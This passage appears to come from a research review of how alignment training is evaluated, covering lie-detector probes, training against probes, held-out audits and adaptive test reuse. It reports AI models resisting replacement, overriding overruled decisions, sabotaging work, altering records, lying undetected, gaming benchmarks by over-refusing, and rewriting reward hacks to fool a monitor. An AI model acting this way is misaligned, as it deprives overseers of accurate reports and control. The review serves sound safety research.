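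A developer who used only the multiple-choice questions would have reported that the documents worked. But the effect on those questions was fairly modest, because all three copies already scored well. The training may have been too weak to affect results on tests that resemble it less, or the later reinforcement learning may have erased its effects.

Documents can have a larger effect on tests that differ from the training data if they explain the reasons for good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on simple chats. In the test, the model was in charge of a company's email, learned from it that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table shows how often two open Qwen models misbehaved.

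| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The test differs greatly in form from the training data but covers a similar subject. The specification discusses self-preservation at length, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. With up to 80,000 chats, training Qwen3 only on chats with reasoning worked about as well as training it on the documents too. Both rates were then close to zero, so the test could no longer show whether either model was better.

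A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues shows why a test that resembles the training data can miss what a model has learned. They gave one model documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to a preference for affordable things, and gave another model documents that attributed the same taste to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both models identically on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second leaned towards pro-American political opinions. Questions about those cheeses could not have revealed the difference, because the documents had linked both values to the same cheeses.

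Google DeepMind adapted the advice method for Gemini 3 Flash and chose four tests that differed from the training data, for example by using tools or long hostile conversations. Fine-tuning on the advice improved results on all four, including a version of the agentic misalignment test. This result from another company supports the claim that the benefits of training on advice carry over to different situations. But Google DeepMind did not compare this training with training on scenarios that resemble the tests, and it used one of the four tests, an automated auditor, to refine its method.

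*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, provides the most extensive evidence that gains can spread beyond the kind of scenarios used in training. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model scored 0.607 on similar conversations, compared with 0.406 for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. It also did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

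Another model had only health conversations in that 5%, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of them, which checks whether a model cheats at impossible coding tasks, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead, they found no significant gain on any of ten tests. The gains therefore depended on what was rewarded as well as on exposure to the conversations.

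Training on one kind of situation sometimes improves behaviour in others. In both OpenAI studies, scores rose on tests similar to the training data, but only the second study produced broad gains. The researchers could see this difference only because they also ran tests unlike the training data.

### New scenarios after a perfect score

The Claude models that followed Opus 4.5 had perfect blackmail scores and no training on honeypots, so they are a good test of what such a score implies. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios for them and ran each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, a startup founder asks an agent on his laptop to tidy up a company file that records a suspicious $35,000 payment to him. Claude Opus 4.6 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 8 runs, Opus 4.7 in 3 and Opus 4.8 in 1.

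In another scenario, the agent objects to an experiment on an AI model, and its managers overrule it. Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both told the team what they had done. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the work, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 runs.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and kept adjusting the scenarios until they found some. They also warn against ranking models by the results. They did not test Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so we can't tell from their work whether models trained on scenarios resembling the test do worse in new situations. Running Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same new scenarios would be a simple first test.

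## Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ran the experiment most similar to the invented company's. Some of the language models they trained with a lie detector became honest, while others learned to lie undetected.

### The set-up

The team first had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each example contains facts, a user's question about them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant is a smartphone app, and its internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. In the truthful answer, the assistant admits the incident, while in the deceptive one it claims everything has been working normally. An answer counts as deceptive only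 if it directly contradicts the facts given.

The experiment assumes two kinds of labeller. Expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. Cheap labellers don't notice lies and tend to prefer them, since a lie often sounds better than the truth. A developer would like to rely mostly on cheap labellers, so Cundy and Gleave use expensive labels on only 5% of the examples to train a probe to detect lies. The probe then checks the 90% of examples set aside for training the model. Answers it flags go to an expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. The remaining 5% are for testing.

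No people took part in this labelling. Each answer instead has a fixed reward: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The labels favour the truth over a lie with probability

exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)),

so an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its own rewards imply 12%, which agrees with the team's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025).)

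The team also varied the probe's threshold for flagging an answer. At the highest threshold, the probe caught about 35% of lies. Catching more than 99% meant also flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it did not write, in this case the labelled pairs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own answers. A separate reward model first learns to predict the labels. The model in training then writes eight answers to each question, and the updates reinforce those that the reward model scores above the group's average. The model can therefore try new kinds of lie and learn which ones score well.

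### When honesty pays

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the expected reward of a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t.

A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, so honesty gets more reward than lying when the average reward for lying, 2 − 3t, is less than 1. This happens when the detector catches more than a third of lies.

| Lies detected | Expected reward of a lie | Reward of the truth | Labels that favour the lie |
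|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1 | 61% |
| 33% | 1 | 1 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 43% |
| 70% | −0.1 | 1 | 30% |
| 90% | −0.7 | 1 | 18% |
| 100% | −1 | 1 | 12% |

On this calculation, even a mediocre detector is good enough, and it saves money compared with random spot checks. Suppose that a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and that a probe trained on 300 known lies catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. The expensive labellers then have to check about 18,000 answers, including those needed to train the probe, and a lie has an expected reward of −0.4. If they checked 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15% of lies, and a lie would have an expected reward of about 1.5, more than a truthful answer would.

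### Why a model can still learn to lie

As Cundy and Gleave point out, the calculation assumes that the model cannot evade the detector. It uses the detection rate for the lies in the dataset, but a model in training can change which lies it tells. Suppose the detector catches 90% of lies overall but only 10% of one particular kind. A model that tells only that kind earns an average of 2 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.7 per answer, more than an honest model. The threshold of one third therefore applies to the lies the model ends up telling. Unless the detector is perfect, a model earns the most by telling only lies that the detector misses.

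Training may not find such lies. The reward model has to learn which lies the detector misses from examples, and a better detector leaves fewer examples. Of the 58,500 deceptive answers in the training set, a detector that catches 57% misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show in a different setting that the expected reward at the start of training doesn't determine the result. They trained models that could either make a claim nobody checks, for a guaranteed reward, or give the honest answer with a proof, for a larger reward if a checker accepted the proof. In a second version, the honest answer was rewarded at random, at the rate at which the model's proofs had succeeded before training, so both versions had the same expected reward at the start. In one comparison, honesty initially earned slightly less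 than bluffing. All four models trained with the checker ended up giving the honest answer in 68% to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible, whereas all four trained with random rewards ended up bluffing. With the checker, getting better at proofs increased the reward for honesty, until it exceeded the reward for bluffing. Cundy and Gleave's rewards can have the opposite effect, because they can reward a model for getting better at lying undetected.

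### What the models learned

Cundy and Gleave examined three trained models closely, on 100 questions.

| Training | Lies the detector catches | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With a detection rate of 57%, the expected reward of a lie from the dataset is only 0.29. By this simple calculation, the model should have been honest, but it lied almost all the time.

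In the wider set of on-policy runs, models lied in over 85% of answers when the detection rate was low and in under 25% when it was above 80%. The change was abrupt, but the paper variously places it at a detection rate of about 60%, 70% or 75%. Some of this variation is real, because the tipping point rose from about 60% to 75% when the team used a stronger reward model that had been told exactly which lies had escaped detection. Most settings had only a few random seeds, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that every estimate is far above one third.

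Off-policy training was much safer. The share of lies rose gradually as the detector got worse, but it stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and never exceeded 65%. At a detection rate of 82%, the labels favour the lie about 23% of the time, and the model lied in a similar share of its answers, 15%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that off-policy models learn how often the labels favour lies overall but largely fail to learn which lies the detector misses. That seems right, although it means the method is safe because it learns less from the labels.

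The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also strongly affected on-policy training. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught 91%, the penalty mattered much less.

The formula given earlier for the optimal model under a KL penalty helps explain this. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers are undetected lies and the rest are truthful. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, which multiplies its odds by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and the optimal model lies about 7% of the time. At β = 0.1, the team's default, the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal model lies more than 99% of the time. The models that stayed honest at the default setting therefore probably did so because training had not reached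 the optimum. This is less reassuring than if honesty had been optimal, because training for longer, or with a stronger reward model or a more capable model, might reach the optimum.

Some of the low lying rates are also less impressive compared with the model's starting point. Before this training, the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in about 22% of its answers, often when the prompt said that somebody was forcing the assistant to lie. The 8% rate is a real improvement on that, but the rate of just under 25% after off-policy training is not. Still, off-policy training did not make the model much worse, even though the labels partly reward lying.

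Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper scheme that penalises every flagged answer without human review, which would save 48,600 expensive checks in their example. In preliminary tests, the results were similar at detection rates between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again, and one model trained at 95% lied far more than expected. A detector set to catch nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that penalising those taught the reward model more about how the detector works.

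### Telling honesty from evasion

A developer who had only the detector could not have distinguished the two on-policy models. Each model's answers rarely triggered the detector used in its training, even though one model lied in 8% of its answers and the other in 93%. Citing the second model's low flag rate as evidence of honesty would have been circular evaluation, and the conclusion would have been wrong.

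Cundy and Gleave avoided this by having GPT-4o judge the answers against the facts in the prompt. Its verdicts weren't used in training, so they were a held-out measurement, though GPT-4o had helped write the dataset. The judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time. That is not accurate enough to show that a model with an 8% lie rate is more honest than one with 15%, particularly on 100 questions, but it is easily accurate enough to distinguish 8% from 93%.

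Few developers could run the same check on ordinary conversations, because it relies on the dataset supplying the relevant facts with every question. A lie detector is most useful when those facts aren't readily available.

The study also rules out damage to the detector, one of the explanations discussed earlier. Even after training, the probe read the original model's activations as that model processed the trained model's answers. The original model never changed, so the trained model could lower the flag rate only by changing its answers. The experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that penalising a model's written reasoning can also teach it to hide its intent.

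The detector was still of some use, however. Nearly all the answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the cut-off used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. Training had used only the detector's verdicts, so it probably put little pressure on the model to push its scores far below the cut-off.

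### How far the results carry

The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them to be honest. The KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, so it helps only if the starting model is honest. Model size had no clear effect within this range, and models of every size were mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies. Lies are somewhat easier to detect in larger models, but these models also learn from fewer examples, so they may need fewer undetected lies to learn how to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong KL penalty, since modern training for reasoning uses increasingly weak ones.

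The study defines lying narrowly, as contradicting a fact in the prompt. An assistant can leave out bad news or mislead with true statements without doing that. The study was therefore not designed to find the kind of displacement described earlier, in which a model stops lying but flatters more.

The labellers followed one fixed formula, whereas real people would also care whether an answer is useful. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and the probe may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Detection rate, exploration and the KL penalty will probably all matter in other settings, though the thresholds may differ. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and additional monitoring that plays no part in the labelling.

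### Frozen and retrained probes

In Cundy and Gleave's study, both the probe and the model it reads stay fixed. Other methods apply the probe to the model being trained and let gradient descent change the activations directly. The model can then satisfy the probe without changing its answers.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda distinguishes between training against a frozen probe and training against one that is repeatedly retrained. If the probe is frozen, the model may learn to evade that particular probe, but the developer can probably train a new one afterwards. If the developer keeps retraining the probe, say every 100 steps, each new probe detects the lies wherever the signal has moved, and training then penalizes that signal too. This pushes the model to evade any probe, and Nanda expects that simple probes would eventually be unable to detect its lies. He also expects retraining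 to make the method more effective, which would tempt developers to do it.

Nanda presents this as a conjecture that needs testing. Libon and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They trained two models that readily comply with harmful requests, penalising activations that a probe classed as harmful. They either kept the probe frozen, updated it after every training step, or replaced it with a new one after every step. Afterwards they trained a fresh probe on each model and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for a single linear probe.

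| Probe during training | Harmful behaviour | Fresh probe, Mistral 7B | Fresh probe, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Persisted | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated each step | Fell substantially | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Replaced each step | Fell substantially | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Nanda was right about the frozen probe. The penalty fell to zero while the harmful behaviour continued, because the activations for harmful and harmless texts had both shifted to the side that the probe classified as safe. The two groups were still separate, so a fresh probe could tell them apart. He was also right that retraining works better. But the loss of readability he feared did not occur, except in some later layers when the team replaced the probe at every step.

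Libon and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated probes for dishonesty. Its score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, as graded by a separate AI judge. The team selected checkpoints by their scores on the same 100 questions, which inflates the result slightly, but luck is very unlikely to explain the largest gain. Fresh probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on texts like those used to train them. On MASK they reached only about 0.7, but probes did nearly as poorly there before the training.

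This evidence against Nanda's worry is useful but limited. Training lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and he expects the damage to come eventually. In the main comparison, the fresh probes were tested on texts from existing datasets. The results show that the trained models still distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones, but a probe might do worse on misbehaviour that the trained model itself produces. Harmful behaviour also fell partly because the models produced garbled text or answered a different question. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests.

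### Evidence from other experiments

A smaller study found a similar result for frozen probes. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on toxic comments while penalising it through a frozen probe. Afterwards, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.94, and a new probe reached 0.97. But the penalty only reduced toxic answers from 38% to 35%, so it may not have put much pressure on the probe.

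In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz used either a probe or a text classifier to choose which answers the model should prefer. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 11% with the classifier. The same classifier measured the toxicity, so the comparison is circular in the classifier's favour. A new probe reached 0.93 on the model trained with the probe but only 0.77 on the one trained with the classifier. If that holds up, keeping probes out of training does not guarantee they will still work. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once, and the results were noisy.

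The closest thing to a confirmation of Nanda's worry comes from image recognition. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds using photos in which the background always matched the bird. They penalised the classifier for relying on the direction in its activations that represented the background. When they kept this direction fixed, the model began to represent the background along a different one. When they recalculated it every 100 steps, some forms of the penalty left the background readable, but others removed it from the final layer so thoroughly that even a new nonlinear probe could not detect it there. Every form of the penalty left the background readable at an earlier layer.

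Losing information about the background does not harm the bird classifier, which should ignore the background anyway. But a similar loss in a model that still lies would remove the signal that a lie detector needs.

Fel and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in language models. The original probe remained largely reliable when its score was used only as a reward. When gradients also passed through the score, the original probe got much worse, but a new linear probe usually worked. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and has an interest in this result. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* also reports that probes used as rewards to reduce hallucination still worked as monitors after training.

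Fel and colleagues found that a frozen detector did better on harmful answers than continuously updated ones, which seems to conflict with Libon and colleagues' results. The results probably differ because the two groups froze different things. Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, so the model could change its activations to get past it. Fel and colleagues applied their detector to a frozen copy of the whole starting model, as Cundy and Gleave did, and used the detector's score as a reward. The model in training could then improve its score only by writing different answers. However, Cundy and Gleave's results show that a model can still learn answers that the frozen copy misjudges.

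Newly trained probes can also fail in language models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a different objective, which moves a model's activations towards a reconstruction of them. At every strength tested, this removed information that probes had been able to detect, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too. The model's ability to predict text did not change, so an ordinary performance measure would not have shown this loss.

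A probe can stop working even if training never uses it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe before reinforcement learning and then left it alone. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, it still ranked true and false cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted, and with its original cut-off the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the cases in which the model was tempted to bluff. A developer who reuses an old probe should recalibrate it on examples whose truth they have established some other way. After training against a detector, those examples should include the trained model's own answers, since its lies may no longer resemble those in the original dataset.

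## Keeping a measurement independent of training

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, GPT-4o detected lies that the probe missed, which exposed the model that lied in 93% of its answers. If GPT-4o had missed the same lies, keeping its verdicts out of training would not have helped. A held-out measurement is useful after training only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training metric.

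### Shared errors

Suppose the invented company has two lie detectors, A and B. It trains against A and saves B for the final check. In a sample of 4,000 answers from before training, the model tells 1,000 lies, and each detector catches 800 of them. For simplicity, neither detector flags a truthful answer.

If B does as well as usual on the 200 lies that A misses, it catches 160 of them, and the two detectors together catch 960. If B misses the same 200 lies, the pair catches 800, no more than A alone.

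The overlap matters even more once the company has trained against A. Suppose the model learns only to evade A. It still lies in a quarter of its answers, but always in ways A misses, so A flags nothing.

| Lies missed by A that B catches | Lies the pair catches before training | B's flag rate before training | B's flag rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 | 960 of 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
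| 80 of 200 | 880 of 1,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 0 of 200 | 800 of 1,000 | 20% | 0% |

If the errors are unrelated, B's flag rate stays at 20% and the company learns that the penalty achieved nothing. If the errors coincide, B's flag rate falls to zero, as it would if the model had become honest. B catches 80% of the original lies in all three cases, so the company can't tell from B's overall accuracy how much its errors overlap with A's.

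To measure the overlap, the company needs a collection of lies that A misses. About one in 16 of the answers that A doesn't flag is a lie, so fact-checkers would have to read about 800 of these answers to find 50 lies. They should repeat this after training, because the model may have learned kinds of lies that weren't in the first sample.

In practice, separate measurements do share errors. Anthropic tested a key part of the system that monitors Claude's training by showing it known examples of reward hacking. It detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. In one of the hacks it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the model grading the task accepted it, and the monitor, which was supposed to catch the grader's mistakes, tended to make the same one.

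### Ways to separate a measurement from training

Developers can change the questions, the scenarios, the method of measurement or the team that does the measuring.

| What changes | What the change can reveal | Errors that may remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Memorised answers | Mistakes by the grader, and anything missing from the scenarios |
| Scenarios | Narrow suppression | Mistakes by the grader |
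| Method | Evasion of the original detector | A mistaken idea of what counts as the fault |
| Team | Faults the developer did not look for | Errors in any tools, data or access the teams share |

New questions are easy to write but separate the measurement from training the least, as the school audit tests showed. New scenarios separate it more, but a model that has learned to fool the grader can fool it in any setting. A new method is probably the most valuable change for detecting evasion. Checking facts by hand and reading activations with a probe are likely to go wrong on different answers, whereas two probes fitted to the same examples may well miss the same lies.

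The main advantage of using a different team is that it has less reason to choose a convenient test. This helps less if the team borrows the developer's detector or sees only the results the developer provides. Outside measurement is also fairly rare. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the safety testing of AI models still happens inside the companies that build them.

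### Ten faults, a hidden benchmark and an audit

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* combined several of these separations. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page it reads. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

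The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per fault. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that an attempt achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an attempt that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, while one that closed 30% on all three scored 30%. This made it hard to win by exploiting quirks in a single benchmark.

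The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the others but with different material. For deception, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives the model different incentives to deceive. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a collection the agents were already scored on, so it was much less independent than DeceptionBench.

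Finally, the researchers ran Petri audits, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, held conversations of up to five turns with the model and scored its worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods improved the Petri score for almost every fault and conversation length. For prompt injection, the score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way to a perfect score, although the agents' best method had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because Petri scores the worst moment in a conversation with an adversary, but a reader who saw only the 82% would expect a much more honest model than the audit found.

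The researchers also audited lower-ranked methods for these two faults, to see whether a better benchmark score predicted a better audit.

| Rank on the optimised benchmarks | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Higher benchmark scores went with much safer behaviour up to the middle of the ranking, but with little further improvement above it. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been nearly as safe as they could get. The flattening could also be partly due to chance, since there were only four methods per fault. The worst method for reducing deception slightly improved the model's benchmark score but made the model more deceptive under audit.

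In a separate search, the researchers accepted only ideas that a judge model found surprising. For sycophancy, the winner of this search beat the winner of the ordinary search on the optimised benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the one from the surprising-ideas search was much safer under Petri. The benchmark scores would have been a poor guide for choosing between these methods.

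### Optimising a single benchmark

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not transfer to other benchmarks. For prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they were optimising. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On the benchmarks each team had not seen, the winning method's average effect was within 0.03 of zero, and for every team that average combined one improvement with two declines.

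Many attempts got high scores by refusing more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that failed the researchers' check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The check was essential because a model that refuses everything would appear very safe on the jailbreak benchmark alone.

Optimising several benchmarks therefore seems to make evasion and narrow suppression harder, as combining monitors did in the code experiment described earlier. This improves the training, but the optimised scores are still circular evidence, so the researchers needed the hidden benchmark and the audit to show that the fixes generalised.

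A held-out check also has to be sensitive enough to find a problem. To make sure safety training did not damage the models' general abilities, the researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on three standard tests. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every winning method passed. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

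They also looked for cheating and excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the excluded runs had reached the top three for its fault. The 2.4% includes only cheating that another Claude model noticed and confirmed, so the true rate may be higher.

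### How a hidden benchmark becomes a validation set

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose among trained models, and the test set to measure the model they chose. The chosen model's validation score is biased upwards because the researchers picked the model partly for that score.

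The hidden benchmark began as a test set, but it became a validation set for the method it was used to select. The researchers took the top three methods for each fault, picked the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark, and used it for the Petri audits and the experiments on larger models.

The bias from such a choice can be estimated. A typical benchmark in the study had about 200 examples, so the standard error of a measured accuracy of 50% is about 3.5 points. If three methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of the three scores will be too high by about 0.85 standard errors, or 3 points, on average. This bias is small compared with many of the gains in the study, but it would matter for a gain of only 5 points.

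The researchers handled this well. For their headline result on the hidden benchmark, they used the method that ranked first on the optimised benchmarks, regardless of its score on the hidden one. They treat Petri as the final test because they didn't use its results to select anything. The replication on larger models is less independent, because they measured it on the same hidden benchmark they had used to choose the method.

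In another of the study's experiments, Petri was no longer independent of training. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Petri scores as its objective. After more than 50 attempts, the best model reached 65% on the researchers' alignment score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is an impressive optimisation result, since the agent used only about 2,400 training examples. But it is weak evidence that the two models are almost equally aligned, because 65% is a score on the training metric. A different audit of both models would make the comparison much fairer.

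### Repeated use of the same test

Using a metric once to choose among three methods biases its scores only slightly, but the bias can grow quickly when developers use each score to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

Suppose a developer takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions on a subject they know nothing about. They fill in many answer sheets at random and ask for the score of each. The best sheet scores somewhat above 50%. The developer can also use the scores to build a new sheet, by reversing all the answers on any sheet that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote across all the sheets on each question.

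| Scores requested | Best random sheet, expected score | Majority-vote sheet, expected score | Accuracy of either method on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

With n test questions and k scores, the error from keeping the best sheet grows roughly as √(log k / n), so it hardly changes between 400 and 1,000 scores. The error from the majority vote grows roughly as √(k/n) until it nears its ceiling, so quadrupling k roughly doubles it. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2014) analyses this problem. If a developer reads off exact scores, the number of adaptive queries they can safely make is at most roughly proportional to the size of the test.

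*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a remedy called the reusable holdout. The developer can query the held-out data only through an algorithm. In one version, the developer calculates a score on the training data, and the algorithm compares it with the held-out score. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times before the developer needs new data.

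The method works because the developer learns little about the held-out data. If all the answers together contain b bits of information, they can lead the developer to at most 2ᵇ different final models. The final model's score is then no less reliable than if the developer had listed 2ᵇ models in advance and picked one. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

√[(b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

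Suppose an algorithm answers only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and stops after the fifth "not confirmed". A thousand unrestricted yes-or-no answers could carry 1,000 bits, but a thousand answers of which at most five are "not confirmed" carry about 43. With 10,000 test questions and δ = 5%, the bound is 4 percentage points for 43 bits and 19 for 1,000 bits.

According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows with the square of the test's size. Ignoring constants, which can be large, a test with 1,000 questions could handle about a million bad hypotheses instead of a thousand. The paper proposes a related method that returns only yes or no.

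These guarantees cover only one kind of error, a score that reflects the test questions better than new questions of the same type. If the invented company put its lie detector behind a reusable holdout, it would get an accurate estimate of how often the detector would flag new answers, but that estimate would still be circular evidence of honesty.

Feedback can also show a model what an instrument misses. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of reward hacking so that its training monitor would be less likely to notice them. When the model had one attempt per example, its rewrites lowered the detection rates, but every hack would still have been treated as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks would no longer have been treated as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically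 hard because Anthropic does not train against the monitor, but the result shows how much protection that policy provides.

### What happened to ImageNet

Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that new test images barely changed the ranking of image recognition models, even though the field had seemed likely to suffer from adaptive reuse. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Later work made even the drop look less worrying. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to the way Recht and colleagues selected the new images. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points they examined unexplained. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little sign of serious overfitting in more than a hundred public competitions.

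Shared errors may be part of the reason. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) showed that image classifiers tend to get the same images wrong. Testing a hundred similar models therefore reveals less about the test set than testing a hundred unrelated ones, and it is less likely that one of them will score well by chance.

AI agents may not be as harmless as people, because they can use feedback more systematically. In the study of automated researchers, the agents scored roughly 150 methods per fault within two days.

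### Accidental exposure

Developers can also train on a measurement without knowing it. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a separation modelled on training, validation and test sets. Anthropic holds out an outer layer of audits and monitoring. When this layer reveals a subtle fault, developers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces the fault and use it to compare possible fixes. The data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic also says it built no close copies of its alignment evaluations for training.

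This is a sensible design, though the outer layer still affects training indirectly because it determines which faults developers work on. If developers use the same audits to guide repairs to one model after another, the audits will gradually become more like a validation set.

Anthropic intended to shield Mythos Preview's written reasoning from the training signal so that people could read it for signs of bad intentions. But a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and some science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

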